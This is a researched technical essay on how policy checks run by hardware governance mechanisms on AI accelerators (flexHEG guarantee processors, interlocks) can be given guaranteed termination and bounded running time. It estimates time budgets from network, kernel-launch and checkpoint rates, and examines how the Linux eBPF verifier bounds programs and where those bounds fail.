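# Guaranteeing that policy checks on AI chips finish on time and at bounded cost

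## Updatable rules on AI chips and the problem of their running time

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors specialised for the matrix calculations involved in training and running AI models. Frontier developers need thousands of these chips and few companies make them, so people who study AI governance have long seen the chips as a convenient place to apply rules. Export controls limit who may buy them. Other proposals would place a small processor beside each accelerator to check the chip's activity against a set of rules, which authorised parties could replace after the sale.

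Such a rule, or policy, is a program or table that determines whether the accelerator may do something. The hardware and software that evaluate it are called a policy engine, and the result, such as allow, deny or throttle, is called a verdict. If the accelerator has to wait for the verdict, a policy that runs too long delays the work, and one that never finishes blocks it permanently. Engineers have faced the same problem in operating systems, blockchains and other systems that run code somebody else wrote and may later change.

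The problem is still hypothetical on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor what chips do, verify claims about it, or enforce limits. Running time matters most for enforcement, where *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) finds that the proposals are still largely policy ideas and not yet designs an engineer could build. Nobody has publicly reported a deployed accelerator that runs updatable policies, so claims about how policies would behave on one rest on design analysis.

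### The flexHEG proposal

One worked-out design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed the concept, and the agency commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the original idea as a device that enforces an agreed ruleset entirely by itself, has no software bugs or physical weaknesses, and reports to nobody. Petrie and colleagues think early versions can't achieve this, and they use a looser definition that includes devices that only verify claims about how a chip was used, as well as devices that block forbidden operations.

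*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes hardware in which a small, auditable "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its use against the rules. It might read the accelerator's memory, incoming instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power draw. A secure enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from physical tampering, either by showing traces of a break-in or by wiping secret keys and disabling the chip. Some versions add an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through, so that the guarantee processor can watch the flow or block it. A modified network card could serve as the interlock.

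When a guarantee processor only observes the accelerator, a slow check delays the certificate while the accelerator keeps running. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, describes an interlock that stops the accelerator from executing any instruction that the guarantee processor has not marked as permitted. With this interlock, a slow check also delays the accelerator's work.

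Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals. The first is for the system to execute general-purpose logic, so that it can support many kinds of guarantee. Goal 18 is minimal impact on the latency and throughput of the links between accelerators, and goal 22 is minimal impact on developers' workflow.

These goals conflict. A general-purpose language can express any computation, including one that never ends. The checks that Petrie and Aarne have in mind range from adding up operation counts to having a large language model read the accelerator's instruction logs. An engineer can measure any existing rule and confirm that it is fast enough. But an updatable device is meant to run rules that have not been written yet, and support for "general-purpose logic" does not guarantee anything about their latency.

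The design goals set no limit on how long a check may run. Goal 5, on automated checking, comes closest, but it calls for checks in "a sufficiently short time" and gives no number. The discussions of the guarantee processor and of updates give no limit either, and the six types of attack listed in the appendix on threat models do not include a slow rule. Petrie and Aarne do warn that designers would have to time the checks carefully, both for security and to spare developers needless restrictions. Their only figures for an acceptable burden are rough guesses about cost in general: 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with high-level support. The lack of a time limit is not a serious fault in a survey of options, but anyone who built the system would have to set one.

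### Four things "it finishes" could mean

An example helps, because several different properties go under the name of finishing on time. In the scheme that Petrie and colleagues outline, guarantee processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result of a training run, recording how much computation went into it. A rule can then trace the receipts back to the run's random starting point, add them up, and refuse to continue if the total exceeds a limit. Suppose, to keep things short, that each result has a single parent:

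```
rule compute_limit(result, limit):
    total = 0
    r = result
    while r is not START:
        total = total + r.operations
        if total > limit:
            return DENY
        r = r.parent
    return ALLOW
```

This rule always finishes if every chain of parents leads back to START. But a bug in the logging could leave two receipts that each name the other as parent, and the rule would then alternate between them. If both record zero operations, perhaps because they cover only data movement, the total never grows and the rule never finishes. It then lacks termination, the property that a program always finishes, however long it takes.

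If the faulty receipts each record one operation instead, the total rises by one on every pass, and the rule is certain to end, with a denial, once the total passes the limit. At a billion passes a second, reaching Petrie and Aarne's example limit of 10²⁶ operations would take about three billion years, so the accelerator's owner is no better off than before.

The obvious fix is to add a counter that stops the rule after N receipts. Anyone can then check from the program text, before installing it, that the loop runs at most N times on any input. If the steps outside the loop take at most a cycles and each pass takes at most c, the whole evaluation takes at most a + cN cycles. A program has bounded cost if it finishes within a stated amount of time and, for a full guarantee, within a stated amount of memory and data traffic. The number c is hard to determine because a pass takes longer when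 it fetches its receipt from distant memory than from nearby memory. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs.

A known limit on running time can still be too large to be useful, as it is when N is 10¹⁵. Conversely, a rule may run quickly on every input anyone has tried, even though nobody can prove that it always will. The counter also creates a problem for honest training runs with more than N receipts in their history, because the loop now ends without a true answer.

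Even with the counter, the running time varies from one evaluation to the next. A history of three receipts takes three passes, and a history of N takes N. To make the time constant, the rule would have to run all N passes every time, doing dummy work once it had its answer, so every evaluation would take as long as the worst case. That might be acceptable because thousands of accelerators working in step are easier to schedule if the checks take a fixed time. A fixed time also keeps anyone who times a check from learning about the data it read, in this case the length of the run's history. Petrie and Aarne ask that the guarantee processor's cryptography leak nothing through timing or power use, and a rule that reads confidential data might need the same protection. Most policies probably need only a limit on running time that is known in advance and acceptably small.

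### What the halting problem forbids

Such bounds may seem impossible because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

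Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never allowing a run above the limit, so no algorithm can correctly decide whether a rule has this property for every rule that a general-purpose language can express.

Both results concern a checker that must answer correctly for every program, and a policy engine doesn't need one. It can use a checker that rejects any rule it cannot prove safe. Such a checker will reject some harmless rules, and their authors will have to rewrite them in a form it can verify. Alternatively, the designer can choose a language that allows only loops with a fixed maximum number of passes, so that every program ends. Such a language cannot express some computations, which is a real loss for a device whose first design goal is generality,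 though perhaps a small one for rules that mostly count and compare.

The other approach is to limit a program's running time instead of predicting it. Whether a program halts is undecidable in general, but running it for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit on the given input. An engine can give each evaluation a budget, in whatever unit it measures, and stop the program when the budget runs out. The weakness is that a program stopped this way has used its whole budget without producing a verdict.

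(Strictly, Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real processor with n bits of state must either halt or repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. One kilobyte of memory already allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, and the observation is of no practical use.)

Petrie and Aarne discuss the halting problem and Rice's theorem in relation to workloads, the programs that developers run on the accelerator. A flexHEG system could analyse a developer's advance declaration of the whole computation. The theorems might limit that analysis, although Petrie and Aarne call it unclear how relevant the limits are to accelerator workloads. Their alternative is to log each operation as the accelerator performs it. Even if nobody can predict which way a program will branch, the log records which branch it took.

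This is correct, and it is a good reason for their recommendation that ambitious research concentrate on such logs. But it applies only to the log being inspected. The rule that reads the log is also a program and can loop forever over a finite record, as the example above did. A finite record can also be enormous. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, 100,000 accelerators working on one job would add about a gigabyte to the log every second. They respond by splitting the analysis among devices or, for some rules, by keeping only a running summary. Their operation counter stores one entry for each source of data, which limits how much the rule must read as long as the number of sources is limited.

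In their overview volume, Petrie and colleagues consider restricting what future updates may contain. They note that this would require a rule language general enough to be flexible and simple enough for people to reason about. They are thinking of backdoors and kill switches, but a language whose programs use predictable amounts of computing resources needs the same balance.

### What could go wrong, and through whom

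The most obvious harm is that an accelerator sits idle while it waits for a verdict. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to scatter thousands of small security circuits through a chip, acknowledges that flaws in those circuits could block legitimate use, but argues that chip designers can handle this risk as they do for the many other blocks in a chip. That argument is fair for fixed circuits, but it does not extend to an updatable rule, which can arrive years after the manufacturer has finished testing.

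Large training runs leave little room for stalls. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. That is one interruption for every five years of a single chip's operation. A policy engine that hung once every five years on each chip would roughly double the number of interruptions, if every hang interrupted the run.

A workload can also starve while the accelerator keeps running, if the checks return verdicts but use up resources the workload needs. A guarantee processor that reads the accelerator's memory takes some of the memory's bandwidth, and a language model that reviews logs on the monitored hardware, an option mentioned in the paper, takes some of that hardware's computing time. Operators might find this harder to notice than a stall because the accelerator doesn't stop.

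Deliberately causing either condition, by exhausting a system's time, memory or bandwidth until it is unusable, is a denial-of-service attack. On AI chips, the danger is that one attack could affect many devices, because they would share a ruleset. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues calls for robustness against attacks that scale across GPUs, such as triggering the tamper response on many devices at once or deleting the keys that authorise updates. A slow rule sent to every device would have a similar effect. In principle a corrected rule could undo it, but the correction cannot be installed if the processor that hangs is also the one that installs updates.

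The most likely cause of a slow rule is a careless author. A rule that traces receipts may run quickly on a test cluster of eight accelerators but take far too long on 100,000, and its author may not have noticed. Approval by several parties does not catch this by itself, because the update check that Petrie and Aarne sketch counts valid signatures and does not examine how much computation the new code needs.

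A hostile rule author could be an authorised party or someone who has stolen that party's signing keys. Petrie and Aarne worry that states might hide backdoors in the system to sabotage accelerators, either by openly disrupting them at a chosen signal or by introducing subtle errors, as the Stuxnet operation did. A rule that becomes very slow under rare conditions would suit this purpose well, because it contains no forbidden instruction and looks like poor programming if discovered. Requiring more signatures makes the attack harder only if the other signatories can recognise such a rule when they read it.

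Finally, a workload owner may make an honest rule run slowly by supplying inputs that take a long time to check. Owners have considerable influence over these inputs, which could include the history of their training runs, the code they send to the accelerator and any declarations they make about it. Petrie and Aarne consider letting developers describe their operations in general-purpose code such as C, while noting the security concerns. The guarantee processor might then have to execute loops written by the party it is inspecting. An owner could benefit from a slow check if the engine lets the work proceed when time runs out, and a customer on shared hardware could use one to slow down another customer. Limiting the size of inputs helps against slow inputs, but it doesn't stop a rule's author from writing an endless loop. Checking the rule's code at installation could catch the endless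 loop, but it also protects against slow inputs only if its bound on running time holds for every input the owner can supply.

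## How much time a policy check has

The time available for a policy check depends on what has to wait for the result. A network message can wait a few dozen nanoseconds before the next one arrives, whereas renewing a three-month licence could take days without a noticeable effect. Because there is no policy engine to measure, estimates of these limits have to start from the speed of existing hardware and measurements of ordinary AI workloads.

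Petrie and Aarne give approximate speeds for the paths where an interlock could sit, mostly for Nvidia's H100 accelerator. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from those speeds by division.

| Path | Speed | Time for 4,096 bytes | Data in 1 ms | Computing power to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its memory | 3 TB/s | 1.4 ns | 3 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, between nearby accelerators | 900 GB/s | 4.6 ns | 900 MB | 3% |
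| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | 32 ns | 128 MB | 0.5% |
| Network card | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | 41 ns | 100 MB | no estimate |

The last column is Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate of the share of an H100's computing power that it would take to encrypt and authenticate all traffic on the path, at about 75 operations per byte. (Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory speed, but 128 GB/s gives the 0.5% they state.)

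Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the repeated unit in Nvidia's GPUs. They count 192 of these on a chip of the newer Blackwell generation, so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192, or 0.5%, of the accelerator's computing power. The Blackwell B300 chip in *Xtrace* (2026), a study of GPU tracing, has 148, which would raise the share to 0.7%. With either figure, encrypting the PCIe traffic would take up most of the processor's capacity, which supports Petrie and Aarne's preference for dedicated encryption circuits. The share is also a poor guide to how fast the processor would run a rule, because GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of similar calculations at once, and a rule that follows receipts one after another can't use that parallelism.

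### Checking each network message

If an interlock holds every message until it passes a policy check, the receiving accelerator and any computation that needs the data must wait for the check to finish. At 800 Gb/s, messages of 4,096 bytes arrive about 24 million times a second, or one every 41 ns. A guarantee processor running at 1 GHz (an assumed speed) therefore has 41 clock cycles to check each message.

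A policy check can do very little in the 41 cycles available for one message. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) measured the delay added by small policies attached to NCCL, the Nvidia library through which GPUs exchange data. The policies were eBPF programs, a format from Linux that allows a computer to verify code before running it. On a fast server processor, they added 80 to 130 ns to each decision, including roughly 30 ns for each table lookup. Even a policy that did nothing took about twice the available time.

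This was acceptable for Zheng's policies because they ran once per collective operation, in which a group of GPUs exchange or combine their data. Combining 128 MiB across eight GPUs took about 394 µs, so a 130 ns policy added 0.03%. The same 128 MiB would fill 32,768 messages of 4,096 bytes, and running the policy on each message in turn would take 4.3 ms, about eleven times as long as the operation itself. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) puts the number of collective calls in a typical training iteration in the hundreds, so checking calls instead of messages takes much less work. But this approach is hard to secure because NCCL is ordinary software on the owner's machine, and an owner could mislabel messages to make them look like part of an approved operation.

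A more ambitious rule might need a million instructions. At one instruction per cycle, that takes 1 ms, during which another 100 MB arrives. To keep up, the engine would need about 24,000 processors working in parallel and enough memory to hold the 100 MB. With a thousand processors, each check can take 41 µs instead of 41 ns, but every message is then 41 µs late.

The engine could instead check a random sample, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for authentication when the hardware is too slow to authenticate everything. The sender attaches something that looks like a signature to every message, but only some signatures are real, and the receiver checks a secret selection of those. Checking one message in a thousand leaves 41 µs on average for each check. The other 999 go through unchecked, so sampling is better suited to catching repeated violations than to preventing even a single prohibited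 transfer.

Another option is to make the policy decision in advance. In the flexHEG design, an accelerator can read a message only if its guarantee processor has received the right decryption key. Once the guarantee processors have agreed on who gets which key, the encryption hardware enforces that decision on every message without running a rule. It can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so it adds almost no delay.

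### Checking each program launch

In GPU computing, a kernel is a program that the host computer sends to the accelerator to run, such as a matrix multiplication. If each kernel must pass a policy check, the accelerator can't start it until the check finishes. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator processes about 10 kernels a second, which would leave 100 ms for each check.

Measured rates are much higher. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing system that Tencent runs on a training cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU generates 10,000 to 100,000 kernel events a minute, or roughly 170 to 1,700 a second. To keep pace, a check would have to finish in 0.6 to 6 ms.

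Inference, the use of a trained model, can be even more demanding. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) ran small language models on a single H100. To process a 512-token prompt, one conventional model launched 850 kernels in 22 ms. A mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts, launched 13,741 in about 260 ms. These figures imply roughly 39,000 and 53,000 launches a second, which leaves about 20 to 25 µs for each check. The tests launched kernels one at a time, but production systems can often record a sequence of kernels and submit it as a unit. A policy engine could then approve the whole sequence once, provided the sequence didn't change.

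A slow check delays work only if the chip finishes its queued kernels before the check is done. The host usually sends kernels ahead of time, and *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in training, counts no preparation delay when the host launches a kernel before the previous one ends. A policy check could likewise run during the previous kernel. Training with large batches leaves plenty of time for this because each kernel runs longer.

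Mixture-of-experts inference often leaves no spare time for a policy check. In one test by Vellaisamy and colleagues, such a model needed about 9,300 kernel launches per token, and the GPU was busy only 15.5% of the time because the host could not send kernels fast enough. If the checks ran one after another, a 1 µs check on each launch would add about 9 ms per token, which is tolerable beside the roughly 200 ms the model took in similar tests. A 1 ms check on each launch would add more than nine seconds per token.

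Running a policy inside the accelerator's own programs would avoid a trip to another processor, but an endless loop in the policy could halt the entire device. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *gpu_ext*, which describes a system they built to run verified policies inside GPU kernels.

### Cluster formation, checkpoints and licences

Less frequent checks have far more time. When a developer starts a job, the guarantee processors could require a list of which accelerators will communicate, and exchange keys only if a rule allows that configuration. The whole job would wait for this check, but large jobs are slow to start anyway. *BootSeer* (2025) found that jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes to start. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), opening the NCCL connections alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about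 200 seconds with 98,000.

A check of a few seconds would be barely noticeable when a job starts, although the job would repeat it at every restart from scratch. A one-minute check after each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run would have taken just under eight hours in all, or 0.6% of the run. Engineers are also working to shorten start-up, so a check that is harmless today could become the slowest part of starting a job. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports a redesign that initialises up to 11 times faster than standard NCCL, which needed over four minutes with 96,000 GPUs. For inference, *FlashBoot* (2026) treats a connection set-up of 10 to 110 seconds as pure overhead, because copying the model weights afterwards takes only about 0.3 seconds.

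The key exchange takes longer as the cluster grows. If each of 100,000 accelerators had to communicate directly with all the others, every guarantee processor would need to encrypt its key about 100,000 times. Assuming each encryption takes 0.1 ms, that would take 10 seconds. Petrie and Aarne note that a central approval service would reduce this work. But the job would then also have to wait for a remote server, and analyzing the rule's code can't establish a limit on how long that server takes to reply.

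During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights from which they can resume after a failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the more complicated checks at these points. If training pauses while the check runs, the time limit depends on how much delay the developer will accept. With hourly checkpoints and a 1% allowance, the check has 36 seconds. If training continues during the check, the check can take most of the hour, but a forbidden run can also keep training for that time.

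Licence renewal gives a policy check the most time. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence specifies a minimum version of the rules, and the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if the licence has expired or the installed rules are older than that minimum. The renewal check doesn't hold up any work if it starts early enough. If it misses the deadline, the accelerator stops altogether, and a data centre whose licences all expired on the same day could lose every accelerator at once. Staggering the expiry dates would limit that damage. Longer licences also let operators ignore new rules for longer, up to three months with a three-month licence.

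### Why one late device delays the others

Large training runs usually proceed in synchronised steps. Each accelerator processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until every contribution has arrived. In a run with 100,000 accelerators, one late verdict from a policy check therefore delays all of them.

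Let p be the probability that a check overruns on a given accelerator during one step. If overruns are independent, all N accelerators are on time with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a delay is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p equal to one in a million and N equal to 100,000, 9.5% of steps are delayed. Limiting delays to 1% of steps would require p to be about one in ten million. Because p covers all the checks an accelerator makes in a step, it rises with the number of checks. If each accelerator makes 100 checks per step, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of overrunning, almost every step is late.

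The assumption that accelerators overrun independently is questionable, because they would run the same rule on similar data. If they always overran together, the chance of a delay would be only p. The real chance would probably fall between p and the figure for independent overruns.

The length of an overrun matters as much as its frequency. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports training steps of about 8.4 seconds on one of Amazon's production workloads. If 9.5% of such steps were 1 ms late, the run would take about 0.001% longer, which is negligible. If they were a second late, it would take 1.1% longer, and if they were 90 seconds late, it would take twice as long. For training, then, a firm limit on how long any check can take is more useful than a low average.

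Slow devices, called stragglers, waste computing time even without policy checks. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance from early 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. They used the recorded timings to simulate how long each job would have taken if every device had kept pace. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

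Slowdowns more often came from developers dividing the work unevenly, or from software pausing to reclaim unused memory, than from faulty machines, which were rarely the main cause. The memory pauses are probably the closest existing parallel to a slow policy check, since healthy hardware stops while a maintenance program runs. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, which seems to contradict the formula above. They suggest that engineers watch the largest jobs more closely and optimise them better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

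Other measurements vary widely. Zhou and colleagues found that slow steps wasted about 7% of the computing time of one 4,096-GPU job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which stragglers affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 34.59% on average. These studies define stragglers differently and cover different clusters, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Small faults can also slow a workload. Liu and colleagues cut the step time of one workload from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds by repairing a degraded network path.

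A training run could avoid waiting for late results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes combining the results after, say, 90% of the model's copies have reported, and adding the late ones to the next batch. Lin and colleagues say developers have not widely adopted such methods, because they worry about the accuracy of the resulting model.

### Logs that grow with the cluster

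Some rules have to examine the whole job, so their running time depends on how much the job records. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB of operation log, or compute graph, a second, assuming each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and each kernel takes 1 KB to record. A single 1 GHz guarantee processor reading the whole log would have 1,000 cycles for each entry.

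At the launch rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, the same log would grow by 17 to 170 GB a second, and the processor would have between 6 and 60 cycles per entry, about as tight a limit as for checking every network message. In *Flare* (2025), full profiling of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs also produced large logs, at 5.5 GB for each training step.

Shorter entries would help. Tencent's raw traces amount to 6 to 60 GB a minute for 10,000 GPUs, or about 60 bytes per event. Zhou and colleagues compress them from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per GPU per step by keeping only how often each kernel ran and how long it typically took. These summaries are enough to find a slow GPU, but a rule could not use them to trace which data went into a model.

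For checks at checkpoints, dividing the log among the devices is more promising. An hour's log at 1 GB a second comes to 3.6 TB, which would take a single network card 36 seconds just to receive. Splitting it evenly among 100,000 guarantee processors gives each one 36 MB. This works well for rules that count things, but less well for rules that follow data from one accelerator to another, which require the processors to exchange results.

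Petrie and Aarne's operation counter uses a tally instead of a growing log. Each entry in an interlock's tally has a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count, so a million sources of data need about 30 MB however long the job runs. Before sending data, an interlock sends its tally. The receiver compares that tally with its own and keeps the higher count for each source, so it doesn't count the same work twice.

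The tally's fixed size makes the time for a comparison predictable, though not negligible. Sending 30 MB at 100 GB/s takes 0.3 ms, and comparing a million entries at 1 GHz takes about 10 ms if each needs ten instructions. One comparison per training step would hardly matter, but one for each of 300 collective operations would add three seconds of work to an 8.4-second step. With 100,000 sources, the added work falls to 0.3 seconds. Petrie and Aarne mention that intermediate devices could shrink the tally further by summarising groups of counts.

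### Checking before, during or after the work

If a developer can fully describe a computation in advance, it can be checked during the several minutes the job spends waiting to start anyway. The guarantee processor then only has to confirm that the accelerators follow the description. Petrie and Aarne point out that this doesn't work for every model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the route depends on the data, so nobody can write down the exact sequence of operations beforehand.

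When a check runs during the work, the accelerator can be allowed to compute slightly past what the check has approved. Petrie and Aarne do this with the operation counter, where an accelerator may still be computing while it sends its results. The tally includes an allowance for operations that might happen during the transfer, and the interlock halts the output if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. The same approach could give checks of other rules more time, if the designer can specify how much unapproved work is acceptable.

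A check that enforces a limit on total computation may have quite a lot of time. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and receive a verdict once an hour. The run can exceed its limit by at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations before the next verdict, or 0.4% of a 10²⁶ limit. Setting the limit slightly lower would compensate for that, so the work can safely be checked afterwards.

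An interlock that enforces a rule against copying a model's weights out of a data centre has to decide before the transfer begins, because even a correct verdict can't bring the data back once it has left. *FlashBoot* describes a large model that takes up 217 GB on each GPU, and an 800 Gb/s network card could send that much in a little over two seconds.

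## How the eBPF verifier makes programs end, and why they can still run too long

eBPF, the format Zheng used for policies on GPU communication, allows administrators to add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without restarting the computer. A program attaches to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet, and runs each time the event occurs. Companies use these programs to filter traffic, monitor other software and enforce security rules. Of the systems in wide use, eBPF is probably the closest to a policy engine on a chip, because people keep loading new code into a place where a slow program holds up other work.

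The kernel translates each eBPF program into machine code and runs it at full speed, so a faulty program could corrupt memory or hang the computer. The kernel avoids slow checks during the run by examining the program at load time, according to the reference page *Verifier* in eBPF Docs. The verifier, which does this examination, rejects any program it can't show to be safe. Hangs are especially harmful because a processor on a standard Linux kernel can't switch to another task until its eBPF program ends (Sahu, 2024, *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech).

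### One program's path through the verifier

Suppose a policy grants each request up to 1,000 units of some resource. In simplified form, it has six instructions:

```
1: n = request.units
2: if n <= 1000, go to 4
3: n = 1000
4: request.granted = n
5: verdict = ALLOW
6: exit
```

The verifier goes through the program twice. On the first pass, it follows the jumps without considering any values. As *SafeBPF* (2024) describes, this pass rejects programs with unreachable instructions or jumps outside the program. It also marks the places where the verifier will later compare paths, which in this program are instructions 2 and 4.

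The second pass simulates the program using ranges of possible values instead of actual numbers. If `request.units` is a 16-bit field, n can be anything from 0 to 65,535 after instruction 1. Both outcomes of the test at instruction 2 are possible, so the verifier splits the simulation into two branches, one with n from 1,001 to 65,535 and the other with n from 0 to 1,000. It follows the first branch through instructions 3, 4, 5 and 6, then returns to the second, which starts at instruction 4. Simulating the second branch to the end would take three more steps, for a total of nine.

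The verifier can often skip those three steps by state pruning. When a path arrives at a marked instruction, the verifier compares the current ranges with those it saved there earlier. If the earlier ranges include every value that is possible now, the rest of the path has already passed, and the verifier stops checking it. The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) works through a program of the same shape, in which pruning reduces the number of instructions checked from nine to six.

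In the example above, a strict comparison would fail because the first path reached instruction 4 with n equal to 1,000, which doesn't cover the second path's range of 0 to 1,000. But the remaining instructions only copy n, which is safe for any value, so the current verifier leaves n out of the comparison. If instruction 4 used n as a position in a table, the verifier would have to compare n and would then have to walk the second path too.

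Once the verifier has followed or pruned every path to an exit, it has shown that the program ends. This is difficult because the number of paths can double at every branch, so twenty successive tests can create more than a million. Kernel developers added pruning in September 2014, three days after the first version of the verifier, and have been refining it ever since.

### From 4,096 instructions to a million

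The first eBPF programs could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops, so a run could execute each instruction only once. At one instruction per nanosecond, a program of the maximum length would take about 4 µs, plus the time for any calls to kernel functions.

Cilium's *Did you know?* (2021), an article from an eBPF networking project, describes a second limit, on how many instructions the verifier can explore before it rejects the program. An instruction explored on three paths counts three times. This limit started at 32,768 and rose in steps to about 128,000. In 2019, Linux 5.2 raised it to one million and dropped the 4,096-instruction limit for privileged users. The 4,096-instruction limit still applies to other users on systems that let them load programs.

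Linux 5.3, also released in 2019, added support for loops. Until then, programmers had to have the compiler write out each pass of a loop separately. The newer verifier accepts a loop if it can follow every pass to the end. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier continues until it has covered all the passes or reached its instruction limit. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, a loop with 20 instructions and a few branches that runs 100 times uses up a few thousand of the million instructions allowed.

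The same page warns against the common mistake of using a packet's length as the number of passes in a loop that scans it. The length is a 16-bit number, so the verifier has to consider up to 65,535 passes, even if real packets are short. Programmers can avoid this by capping the number of passes at, say, 100.

The receipt-tracing rule for an AI chip would need its counter for the same reason. Without the counter, the verifier would reject the rule, even if every real chain of receipts were short. If each pass took ten instructions, the verifier could accept a limit of nearly 100,000 receipts.

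### Explored instructions and running time

The one-million limit applies to the verifier's work. It doesn't directly limit how long a program runs or how many instructions it executes, which can be more or fewer than the verifier processes.

Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, measured the verifier in Linux 7.1-rc1. For a three-instruction loop with K passes, the verifier explored 3K + 13 instructions. It accepted the loop with 50,000 passes and rejected it with 350,000. They also tested a chain of branches, each of which either added its own distinct number to a running total or left the total unchanged. Because every path ended with a different total, pruning could not merge them. The verifier explored 393,224 instructions for sixteen branches and exceeded its limit with eighteen. The results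 fit the formula 6 × 2ᴺ + 8 for N branches, so seventeen would have passed. A single run of the rejected eighteen-branch program takes only one path and executes a few dozen instructions, apart from its calls to a random-number function.

Nested loops can exceed the limit almost as easily. *BPF verifier complexity limit* (viveksb007, 2026) describes a program of 38 instructions with an inner loop of 300 passes inside an outer loop of 280. Each of the 84,000 inner passes adds about 13 instructions to the verifier's count, and the verifier rejected the program when the count reached 1,000,001. It accepted a version with 255 outer passes after exploring 997,068 instructions. At one instruction per nanosecond, the rejected version would finish in about a millisecond.

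For programs like these, the verifier's limit keeps the running time short. Sahu wrote a loop that used the full allowance of a million explored instructions without calling any kernel functions, and it ran for 0.69 ms. On an AI chip, that would be acceptable for a policy check run at a checkpoint but far too slow for one run on each network message.

An accepted program can execute far more instructions than the verifier explored. Since Linux 5.6, programs can contain global functions, and the verifier checks each one once, on its own, however often the program calls it. Suppose a loop makes 50,000 passes of ten instructions, and each pass calls a global function whose own loop makes 40,000 passes of ten instructions. The verifier would explore about 500,000 instructions for the outer loop and 400,000 for the function, which is within the limit. When the program runs, it executes the function's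 400,000 instructions on each of the 50,000 passes. That is about 20 billion instructions, which take 20 seconds at one per nanosecond.

(viveksb007 also moved the inner loop of the rejected program into a function of its own, and the verifier then accepted it after 6,742 instructions. This looks like the same effect, but the function was a static one, which according to eBPF Docs the verifier follows again at every call. The compiler may have moved the call out of the outer loop, since it returns the same result each time.)

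A program can also jump to another, separately loaded program through a tail call. The verifier applies its limit of a million instructions to each program separately, so developers often split up a program that is too complex. The kernel permits 33 tail calls in a row, so a chain can contain 34 programs. A chain of 34 programs like Sahu's loop would take about 23 ms, even though each one passes the verifier.

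### Analysing a loop without walking every pass

Kernel developers are trying to make the verifier accept more safe programs. One problem is that it sometimes explores branches that can never occur. It records facts about each value in several forms, including ranges and a list of known bits, and these can contradict each other. In an example from Vishwanathan and colleagues, a value's recorded range is 0 to 15, but its known bits fix it at exactly 15. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it explored the branch in which the value is at most 10.

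Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a serious consequence of this. The verifier refused valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, which cut off an entire cluster's network. Their fix compares all the forms before the verifier follows a branch, and drops the branch if no value fits all of them. In their tests, the impossible branch led to the long loops and branch chains described above. With the new check, the verifier accepted all of these programs after ten instructions.

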